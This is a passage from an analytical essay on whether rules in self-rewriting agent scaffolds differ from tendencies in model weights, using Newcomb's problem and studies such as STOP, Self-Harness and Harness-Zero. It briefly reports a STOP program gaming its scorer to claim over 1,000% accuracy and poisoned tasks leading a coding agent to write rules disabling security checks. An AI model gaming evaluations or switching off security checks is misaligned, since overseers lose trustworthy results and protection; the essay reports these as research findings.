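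This arrangement leaves most of the decision about whether to keep a designer's decision rule to the model. For example, one proposed version might change line 6 to the evidential question, while another might move the probability request outside the loop to save calls. These changes conflict because the evidential question needs a separate answer for each option. In a selection loop that uses scores, the choice between them would depend on chance or cost. In ELITE, the model chooses by reading the code, and its list of criteria doesn't include preserving the original decision theory. Any preference the model has could therefore affect the outcome in every generation.

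The fixed checks offer simple protection, though. They already restrict which files a change may touch and test for certain conditions, so a designer could add a check that line 6 matches the original exactly. That would preserve the wording of the question, but how the model answers it could still change.

### Why some part always stays fixed

A system with a fixed editor can improve only in ways that the editor can find. A second editor could improve the first, but then the second would be fixed, and each added editor would have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues give this infinite regress as the reason for hyperagents, in which one program edits itself and no higher level is needed.

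An agent that edits itself doesn't need a series of higher-level editors, but something still has to run the program, give it the archive and decide which version is in charge. In the experiment with editable parent selection, every agent could carry its own selection rule, so the system needed a way to decide whose rule applied. The researchers wrote a rule that the newest agent's would apply. If the agents could edit that rule too, they might disagree about it, and the system would need another rule to decide whose version counted.

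Measuring self-improvement runs into the same regress, because designers also care how well an improver improves other improvers, and how well those improve others in turn. Zelikman and colleagues describe a way to define all of this at once by repeatedly tossing a weighted coin:

```
with probability λ:      score the improver on the ordinary tasks
with probability 1 - λ:  have it write a successor, then toss again for the successor
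```

The process ends with probability 1, after an average of 1/λ steps, counting the final one on ordinary tasks. When λ is 0.25, the average is four steps, and the improver itself gets 25% of the weight, its successor 19% and the one after that 14%, with each later generation counting for less. The definition covers every level without needing a separate measure for each, but someone still has to choose λ and the ordinary tasks.

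Zhang and colleagues accept that every system has some parts it cannot change, such as its hardware, environment and objective. They want later systems to be able to change more of these parts, eventually even the hardware. For now, designers can decide which rules a system cannot change, and STOP's budget limits show why that decision matters.

A model can still exploit mistakes in a rule that it cannot edit. In an early version of STOP, the scoring function compared a program's predictions with the correct labels and divided the number of matches by the number of test cases. One rewritten program returned its predictions in an array of a different shape, which made the unmodified function count far more matches than there were test cases and report an accuracy of over 1,000%.

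## Whether a rule in code still differs from a rule in weights

A designer can lock a line of code, but the model still supplies the numbers that the line compares. In a self-rewriting system, the model may also have written the line, which makes it less clear what a designer gains by putting a rule in the scaffold.

The agent is still a pair (θ, Σ) of weights and scaffold. When a model writes the scaffold, the agent's behaviour b comes about in two steps:

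```
Σ = g(θ_w, Σ_0, E, K)      a model writes the scaffold
b = f(θ_r, Σ)              a model runs it
```

θ_w stands for the weights of the model that writes the scaffold, and θ_r for the weights of the model that runs it. Σ_0 is the designer's starting scaffold, E is the evidence from test runs, and K is the retention rule.

One can argue from these two lines that the distinction no longer holds. If one model does both jobs, θ_w and θ_r are the same weights. Those weights produced every rule the editor wrote, and they produce the probabilities and payoffs when the rule runs. A model that leans towards evidential reasoning could write the evidential question into line 6, or leave the causal question there and answer it with evidential numbers, and the agent would take one box either way.

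The opposite argument is that the same weights will produce a different scaffold from a different starting point, different test results or a different retention rule. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) gives an example from a study at Google. The model editing the scaffold proposed raising the limit on an agent's turns from 12 to 18. The change helped on the development tasks, but it lowered the score on the validation tasks and used too many tokens, so a fixed test rejected it and the final scaffold kept the designers' limit of 12.

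Both arguments treat "in code" and "in weights" as single properties, but each phrase covers at least five:

| | Rule in a hand-written scaffold | Rule in frozen weights | Rule in a model-written scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | The designer | Nobody directly; training produced it | The model, the designer or both |
| Can people read it? | Yes | Hardly | Yes, except for what the model's replies add |
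| How long does it last? | Until a person edits it | Until somebody retrains the model | Until the system accepts an edit to it |
| Does it bind the model? | Only where code enforces it | No, it is a tendency of the model | Only where code enforces it |
| Does it work with another model? | Often | No | Sometimes |

### Who wrote the rule

Models that start from the same scaffold can end up with different rules. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, gave three models the same short system prompt and the same basic tools for handling files and running commands. (Their paper comes from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Its subtitle is the same as the main title of Google's paper, but the studies are separate.) Each model attempted a set of tasks, and an evaluation system grouped its failures by cause. The same model then proposed several small edits to the scaffold.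 A fixed rule compared the number of passes before and after each edit on two sets of tasks, and accepted the edit if

```
change on set 1 ≥ 0,   change on set 2 ≥ 0,   and at least one change > 0
```

The model saw its failures on the first set only. The table shows pass rates on both sets together, in percent, for the initial and final scaffolds.

| | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
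|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.2 → 53.9 | 46.0 → 52.5 | 48.6 → 58.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.0 → 36.7 | 19.5 → 41.5 | 22.5 → 52.2 |
| GLM-5 | 46.1 → 57.0 | 52.0 → 55.5 | 44.4 → 85.0 |

All nine combinations improved on both sets. The paper calls the second set held-out, but the acceptance rule used it, so some of the gain there may come from edits that scored well by chance.

The models kept different edits. For the terminal tasks, MiniMax added an instruction to create the required output file early and a message that tells the agent to change course after 50 tool calls. Qwen limited itself to three exploratory steps in a row and forbade exact repeats of a failed command. GLM-5 wrote instructions for making changes to its environment persist between commands. The designers gave all three models the same starting point, so these rules did not come from the designers. But the experiment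 doesn't show that the models' writing habits explain the differences, because each model was also responding to its own failures.

An attacker outside the system can also choose what a rule does, even when the model writes it. Shah and Kathrotia review research in which a few poisoned training tasks led a self-modifying coding agent to write permanent rules that switch off security checks. The agent then followed those rules on later tasks that were not poisoned.

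In code, people can at least trace these origins. A version history can show whether line 6 still has the designer's wording and, if not, which edit changed it and which failures the editor was reading at the time. No comparable record exists for a tendency a model acquired in training.

### What an agent can read about itself

The Decoder's *New review paper argues code is how AI agents think and act* covers a review by researchers who value code partly because both people and the agent can inspect a program's intermediate results. The agent can also open every file in its own scaffold, but it cannot read its weights in the same way.

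In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) connect this asymmetry with the question of when a machine can build another at least as complex as itself, which the mathematician John von Neumann studied in the 1940s. Von Neumann thought there was a threshold below which each generation is simpler than the last and above which complexity can grow. He also concluded that a self-reproducing machine needs one part that does the building and another that holds a description of the whole machine. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang propose a similar threshold for self-improvement, which a system can pass only if it can obtain and use an adequate description of whatever it is improving.

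Their formal argument relies on Kleene's second recursion theorem. For any computable procedure g with two inputs, there is a program e such that

```
e(y) = g(e, y)       for every input y
```

In other words, a program can always work as if its own source code were one of its inputs. If g(e, y) means "simulate program e on input y, then look for a better version of e", the theorem guarantees that some program does this to itself, but it doesn't show that any language model is such a program. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a rewrite is an improvement, so even an agent with a complete description of itself sometimes couldn't tell.

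An adequate description depends on what the system is improving. For a bare language model, the description has to cover the parameters and the machinery that runs them, but it need not be a literal copy of every weight. The paper concludes that current models show only "quasi-introspection", such as monitoring some of their own reasoning. It treats this as a judgment about present architectures, not a consequence of the theorem.

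A scaffold meets the requirement much more easily, since its source code describes it completely. But the scaffold is only part of the agent. From lines 8 to 10 of the example, a model can work out that the agent will take both boxes if line 6 returns the same probability for each option. The file doesn't show which probabilities the model will return, so the model has to test itself on the question, as an outsider would. If 100 trials all gave evidential numbers, it could be 95% confident that it gives other numbers less than about 3% of the time, but only for that wording of the question.

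An agent that wanted to preserve its decision theory could therefore check the scaffold's code by reading it, but would have to check the weights by sampling the model's outputs. Anyone else trying to determine which theory the agent follows faces the same limit. If they find no causal rule in the scaffold, they still can't tell how the agent chooses, because the rule may be in the weights.

### How long the rule lasts

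Engineers often put a rule in code so that it will stay the same. But when a system rewrites its own scaffold and keeps the model frozen, a tendency in the weights can outlast a rule in the code. A survey by Ren and colleagues likewise describes changes to the weights as slower and more stable than changes to the scaffold.

Models seem quick to replace scaffolds, even their own. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models build scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. In each of 27 runs, a model built a scaffold, received a record of its play in five games using that scaffold, and had two opportunities to revise it. The model was allowed to leave the scaffold unchanged each time, but it never did.

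The revisions did not reliably improve the scaffolds. After two revisions, the average score on 20 held-out games had risen by 2.8 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 7.4), and 12 of the 27 scaffolds scored lower than at the start. Keeping whichever of each scaffold's three versions did best on the five development games would have raised the average gain to 4.5 points. The study compared whole scaffolds, so a particular rule could have survived inside a revised one. Still, the models and the code they wrote are the same in both cases, so the difference between 2.8 and 4.5 comes entirely from how the version to keep was chosen.

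A rule can also disappear during a task. When a conversation grows too long for the model to take in, the scaffold summarises the older messages, and Shah and Kathrotia list the loss of user constraints as one of the common results. A rule enforced by the program's code doesn't depend on what remains in the conversation.

If a designer's rule survives because the model can't edit the file containing it, the designer is responsible for its survival. If the model can edit the file, the rule's survival is harder to interpret. The model may never have touched the rule, or it may have kept writing it back, as Stroganov's models did with words such as "honesty". In the second case, the rule would probably return even if somebody deleted it, so it is in the weights at least as much as in the code.

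### Whether the rule binds the model

A rule binds a model if no reply from the model can override it. Google's study compared binding rules with rules the model can override. Shah and Kathrotia started with a scaffold of 142 lines of Python in four files, which handled the conversation history, the number of turns, the tools and the check before finishing. Gemini 4 Carbon edited this scaffold, and Gemini 3.8 Flash ran it on bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Lite. The 40 held-out tasks were split evenly between the software project used for development and a second project.

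With the starting scaffold, Flash often used up its turns or declared a task finished without having changed any code. In one version of the experiment, the editor could only add written rules to a file that Flash read. Its first rule, which Flash often broke, forbade finishing with an empty or untested change. On the second project, the number of runs that ended without a tested change rose from three to six out of 20. The rise could be due to chance, but the rule did not prevent the behaviour.

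In another version, the editor could change the code one file at a time, and each change had to pass the fixed tests described earlier. The editor wrote a check that prevents the run from ending unless the agent has changed something, the changed files compile and a test passes. With this scaffold, no run on the second project ended without a tested change.

| Scaffold | Solved by Gemini 3.8 Flash | Tokens per task | Solved by Gemini 4 Argon |
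|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 5.0% | 115,000 | 10.0% |
| Written rules added | 2.5% | 61,000 | 15.0% |
| All four files rewritten at once, without tests | 42.5% | 452,000 | 30.0% |
| One file at a time, with tests | 40.0% | 47,000 | 37.5% |

The token counts are for Flash. Each task is worth 2.5 points, so Flash completed one fewer task with the written rules, and the two versions with new code differ by one task. The rise from 5% to 40% is too large for chance, but the check before finishing is not the only cause. The same scaffold also summarised old output, which stopped Flash from filling its context with files it had already read. The search for code changes also used 100 trial runs, compared with 24 for the written rules.

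A rule in weights can have the same effect as a rule in code. Gemini 4 Argon, a stronger model, never finished with an empty change, even with the starting scaffold. A rule in code applies only to the cases that the code covers. The check lets the agent stop without a test if it makes its last edit on its final turn, and one of Argon's 20 runs on the second project ended this way.

A rule written in a Python file does not necessarily bind the model. Many of the edits in *Self-Harness* are inside Python functions that only return text for the prompt. Qwen's limit of three exploratory steps, for example, is a sentence that the model can ignore. For MiniMax's limit of 50 tool calls, the code controls when a message appears, but the model can still fail to act on it.

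In the ten-line scaffold, the causal wording of line 6 is also only a request, but code that reuses one forecast for every option does bind the model. We can attribute the causal choice to the code alone only in that version.

### Swapping the writer and the runner

Researchers could separate the contributions of code and weights by having two models each write a scaffold, then running both scaffolds with both models. If the agent's choice depends only on which model wrote the scaffold, the rule is in the code, and if it depends only on which model is running, the rule is in the weights. If it depends on the combination, neither the code nor the weights alone contain the rule.

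Here is how four possible scaffolds would behave in Newcomb's problem. Suppose model X gives whichever kind of probability the prompt requests, but takes both boxes when it chooses directly. Model Y gives evidential probabilities however the prompt is worded, and takes one box when it chooses directly.

| Scaffold | Run by X | Run by Y |
|---|---|---|
| Gets one forecast and reuses it for both options | Both | Both |
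| Asks the causal question about each option | Both | Only B |
| Asks the evidential question about each option | Only B | Only B |
| Passes the whole problem to the model | Both | Only B |

When the scaffold reuses the forecast, it makes the same choice whichever model runs it. When it passes the whole problem to the model, the choice depends only on the model. In the two middle rows, the wording changes what X does but not what Y does. So whether the decision theory is in the code or in the weights can vary between scaffolds, and even between models running the same scaffold.

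*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) distinguishes between writing useful updates to a scaffold and benefiting from an updated one, the two sides of this design. According to Shah and Kathrotia's summary of the results, models above a basic level of competence write updates of about equal quality and differ mainly in how much they gain as the runner. Models of moderate ability gain the most. Very weak models often fail to follow the new rules, and the strongest need the help mainly on long, complex tasks. This is some evidence that which model writes the updates matters less than one might expect, at least for test scores.

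A swap needs a third factor, though, because a scaffold also depends on whose failures the editor was reading. Existing studies combine the three in different ways:

| Study | Wrote the scaffold | Supplied the test runs | Ran the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM on SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with proposals from o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet |
| DGM on Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with proposals from o1 | o3-mini | o3-mini, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet |
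| Self-Harness | Each of three models | The same model | The same model |
| Google's study | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon |

None of these studies fully swaps scaffolds between models. Self-Harness tested each model only with its own scaffold, so its results don't show whether MiniMax's scaffold would have suited GLM-5. In Google's study, Gemini 4 Argon, the second runner, also took over editing when Carbon ran out of time on long prompts, so Argon may have written some of the code it later ran.

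The DGM's Polyglot run is the most informative case because Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the scaffold edits, while a different model, o3-mini, produced the failures that guided them. The finished scaffold roughly doubled o3-mini's score but barely helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is one run on one benchmark, but it counts against the view that model-written code merely expresses the tendencies of the model that wrote it.

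*MoHA* (Chao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that answer questions about long videos, supports the same conclusion. In these agents, a planner model decides which parts of a video to examine and an observer model reports what is there. A judge model reads the planner's failed attempts and recommends additions to the scaffold from a fixed list of five, such as a memory or a step that verifies the answer, so the planner does not write its own scaffold. The system keeps an addition only if it helps enough on validation questions. Chao and colleagues adapted a scaffold to each of three planners in this way, then ran every scaffold with every planner. The table gives accuracy on long videos in percent.

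| Scaffold | Run by GPT-5.5 | Run by Qwen3.5-27B | Run by Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 66.2 | 53.9 | 22.8 |
| Adapted to GPT-5.5 | **77.3** | 50.4 | 41.9 |
| Adapted to Qwen3.5-27B | 71.6 | **65.2** | 35.5 |
| Adapted to Qwen3.5-9B | 67.7 | 57.0 | **51.1** |

Averaged over the three planners, the adapted scaffolds score almost the same, at 56.5, 57.4 and 58.6. But planners average 64.5 with the scaffold adapted to them and 54.0 with one adapted to another planner, compared with 47.6 before adaptation. The evidence and the retention rule are therefore enough to fit a scaffold closely to a model that wrote none of it. An advantage for matched pairs in a swap experiment would not prove that models put their own habits into the scaffolds they write.

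The same addition can also have opposite effects on different models. Verifying answers lowered validation accuracy by 21.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 26.6 for the smaller Qwen model, but raised it by 3.1 points (about one question in 32) for the larger Qwen model. The verification step is the same in each case, so a designer can't tell from reading it whether the agent will do better or worse.

### Scaffolds that move to other models

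Most other experiments take a finished scaffold and change only the model that runs it, with widely varying results. The DGM's SWE-bench scaffold helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than it had helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model it was developed with. Google's tested scaffold raised Argon's score from 10.0% to 37.5%. The scaffold from the untested rewrite lost 12.5 points when moved from Flash to Argon, which Shah and Kathrotia attribute to Argon's longer reasoning accumulating over up to 28 turns.

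In *MemoHarness* (2026), a scaffold developed with GPT-5.3-Codex improved all six other models tested on Terminal-Bench, with gains ranging from 3.8 points for GPT-4.1 to 23.3 for GLM-5. In *AutoSaddler* (2026), a scaffold that Claude Opus 4.6 had optimised for itself raised the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 from 30.0% to 35.6%. In *TTHE* (2026), a scaffold developed with a DeepSeek model raised GPT-5.5 from 36% to 68% on a batch of database questions, but the scaffold had evolved on the same batch, so it may have been partly fitted to those questions.

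*VERSE* (2026) found much less transfer. The average gain from ten scaffolds for software tasks almost vanished when another model ran them. Components that fix errors common to many models, such as mistakes in quoting shell commands, still helped, but those that correct one model's peculiarities did not. Ursekar and colleagues also found that transfer between models was fragile. In *ExpHarness* (2026), scaffolds moved from a large model to a small one did worse than scaffolds trained with the small one.

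The distinction between common errors and peculiarities probably explains much of the disagreement, since the models in some studies share more weaknesses than those in others. Baselines matter too. The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber’s vision* reports that one of the HGM's agents solved 49% of SWE-bench Lite with GPT-5-mini and 57% with the larger GPT-5. Without a score for GPT-5 in the starting scaffold, we can't say how much of the 57% is due to the rewriting.

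Written guidance can transfer between models, as code can. *Code-to-Harness* (2026) tested a fixed text of advice on optimisation problems and measured how far each model's solutions fell short of the best one. The advice reduced the average shortfall in all six combinations of model and task. Although Google's written rules failed with Flash, these results indicate that text isn't useless in general. It helps when a model can and does follow it, but it doesn't force the model to comply.

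These scores don't measure whether a decision theory carries over to a new model, though. A scaffold that reuses one forecast would take both boxes with any model, even one whose SWE-bench score it didn't improve. And if line 6 asks an ambiguous question, a scaffold could raise the scores of six models but one-box with three of them and two-box with the others. To find out whether the rule carries over, researchers would have to repeat the Newcomb-like problem with each model, as well as the benchmark.

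### Moving a rule from code into weights

All of the experiments so far keep the weights frozen. If training continues, a rule that began in a scaffold can end up in the model. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Zero*, do this on purpose, in three stages:

1. A model-driven loop improves a scaffold for a type of task, adding tools, instructions and code that checks or blocks actions.
2. A student model then works on training tasks in a minimal scaffold with one tool. A second model, the reviewer, reads each of the student's replies before it takes effect. Guided by the improved scaffold, the reviewer either passes the reply or replaces it with a corrected one.
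3. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the accepted replies more probable. The improved scaffold and the reviewer are then no longer needed.

The student was Qwen3.5-9B, and the tasks involved spreadsheets, simulated apps and chemistry. Training raised its average success rate in the minimal scaffold from 23.3% to 44.3%, slightly above the 41.7% that the untrained model reached with the improved scaffolds. The trained model also used 27–86% fewer tokens per task. Ye and colleagues identified 28 patterns of behaviour that the improved scaffolds had produced and the untrained model lacked, and found that training recovered 82.3% of them on average.

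Moving a rule from code into weights changes most of the five properties. While the rule is in code, people can read it, delete it or run it with another model. Once it is in the weights, it works in another scaffold but not with another model, and removing it requires more training. It also stops being binding. Ye and colleagues describe how code that blocks a risky action becomes a warning to the reviewer. The reviewer then corrects the student's reply, and the student's weights shift towards the corrected version. The student now tends to avoid the action, but nothing blocks it, and recovery of 82.3% is well short of a guarantee.

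A rule applied by a reviewer can also bind without being in code. In a comparison that involved no training, Ye and colleagues ran two strong models either inside the improved scaffolds or with a reviewer applying the same guidance. Across six settings, the reviewer averaged 81.1% and the scaffolds 78.1%. The reviewer's corrections bind the student because they replace its replies before those replies take effect, although nothing forces the reviewer to apply the guidance correctly.

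A decision theory might not survive this transfer, because training can pass on only what appears in the accepted replies, and these leave out the reviewer's reasoning. On an ordinary programming task, a causal scaffold and an evidential one should lead to the same patch. If the replies contained only the patch, the two scaffolds would produce the same training data, and the student would learn neither theory. The theory could pass into the weights only if the replies included its reasoning, such as a sentence beginning "if I learned that I had done this", or if some tasks involved predictors or copies of the agent.

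In other experiments, researchers alternate between training the model and rewriting the scaffold, or optimise the two together. In their review of this work, Ye and colleagues note that the gains may depend on the particular scaffold. They cite a controlled study of coding agents by Le and colleagues (2026), in which changing the scaffold at test time affected performance more than changing the training method did. Training on feedback from several scaffolds did not help the models in a minimal scaffold that was not used in training. When the model and scaffold are both optimised, the weights and the code adapt to each other, so replacing either one could remove a rule that neither contains alone.

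### Attributing a decision theory

A natural way to attribute a choice is to change one thing at a time and see whether the choice changes:

| Change only this | If the agent now chooses differently, the choice depended on |
|---|---|
| The starting scaffold, followed by the same editing process | The designer |
| The model that writes the edits | The writer's weights |
| The model whose failures guide the edits | The evidence |
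| One line of the finished scaffold | The code |
| The model that runs the finished scaffold | The runner's weights |

Several of these can be true at once. In Google's study, for example, the 12-turn limit depended on both the designers' starting code and the test they built to reject costly changes.

The method can also fail, as the earlier table of models X and Y shows. Suppose Y runs the scaffold that asks the evidential question, and the agent takes only box B. The agent still takes only B if we switch to the causal question and keep Y, or if we keep the evidential question and replace Y with X. The test therefore suggests that neither the code nor the weights caused the choice. But if we make both changes, the agent takes both boxes, because either the original code or the original weights were enough to produce the first choice. This situation may be common when one model both writes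 and runs a scaffold, since a model that gives evidential answers might also write evidential questions. Researchers would have to test every combination of changes to detect it.

Which attribution matters depends on the purpose. Lehmann and Vahdati measure the capability of the complete system, which is also the safest unit for predicting what an agent will do. A designer who wants to change the agent's decision theory, however, needs to know which kind of change will work. With Y and the evidential question, rewording the question would have no effect, but rewriting the code to reuse one forecast would make the agent take both boxes.

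In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who reads the scaffold's code can predict the agent perfectly without access to the model if the scaffold reuses one forecast. If the scaffold instead passes the problem to the model, the choice can't be read from the code, and the predictor needs the weights or a record of the model's past answers. Similarly, two agents with identical scaffolds but different models can treat each other as copies in a Prisoner's Dilemma only if the scaffold determines the choice.
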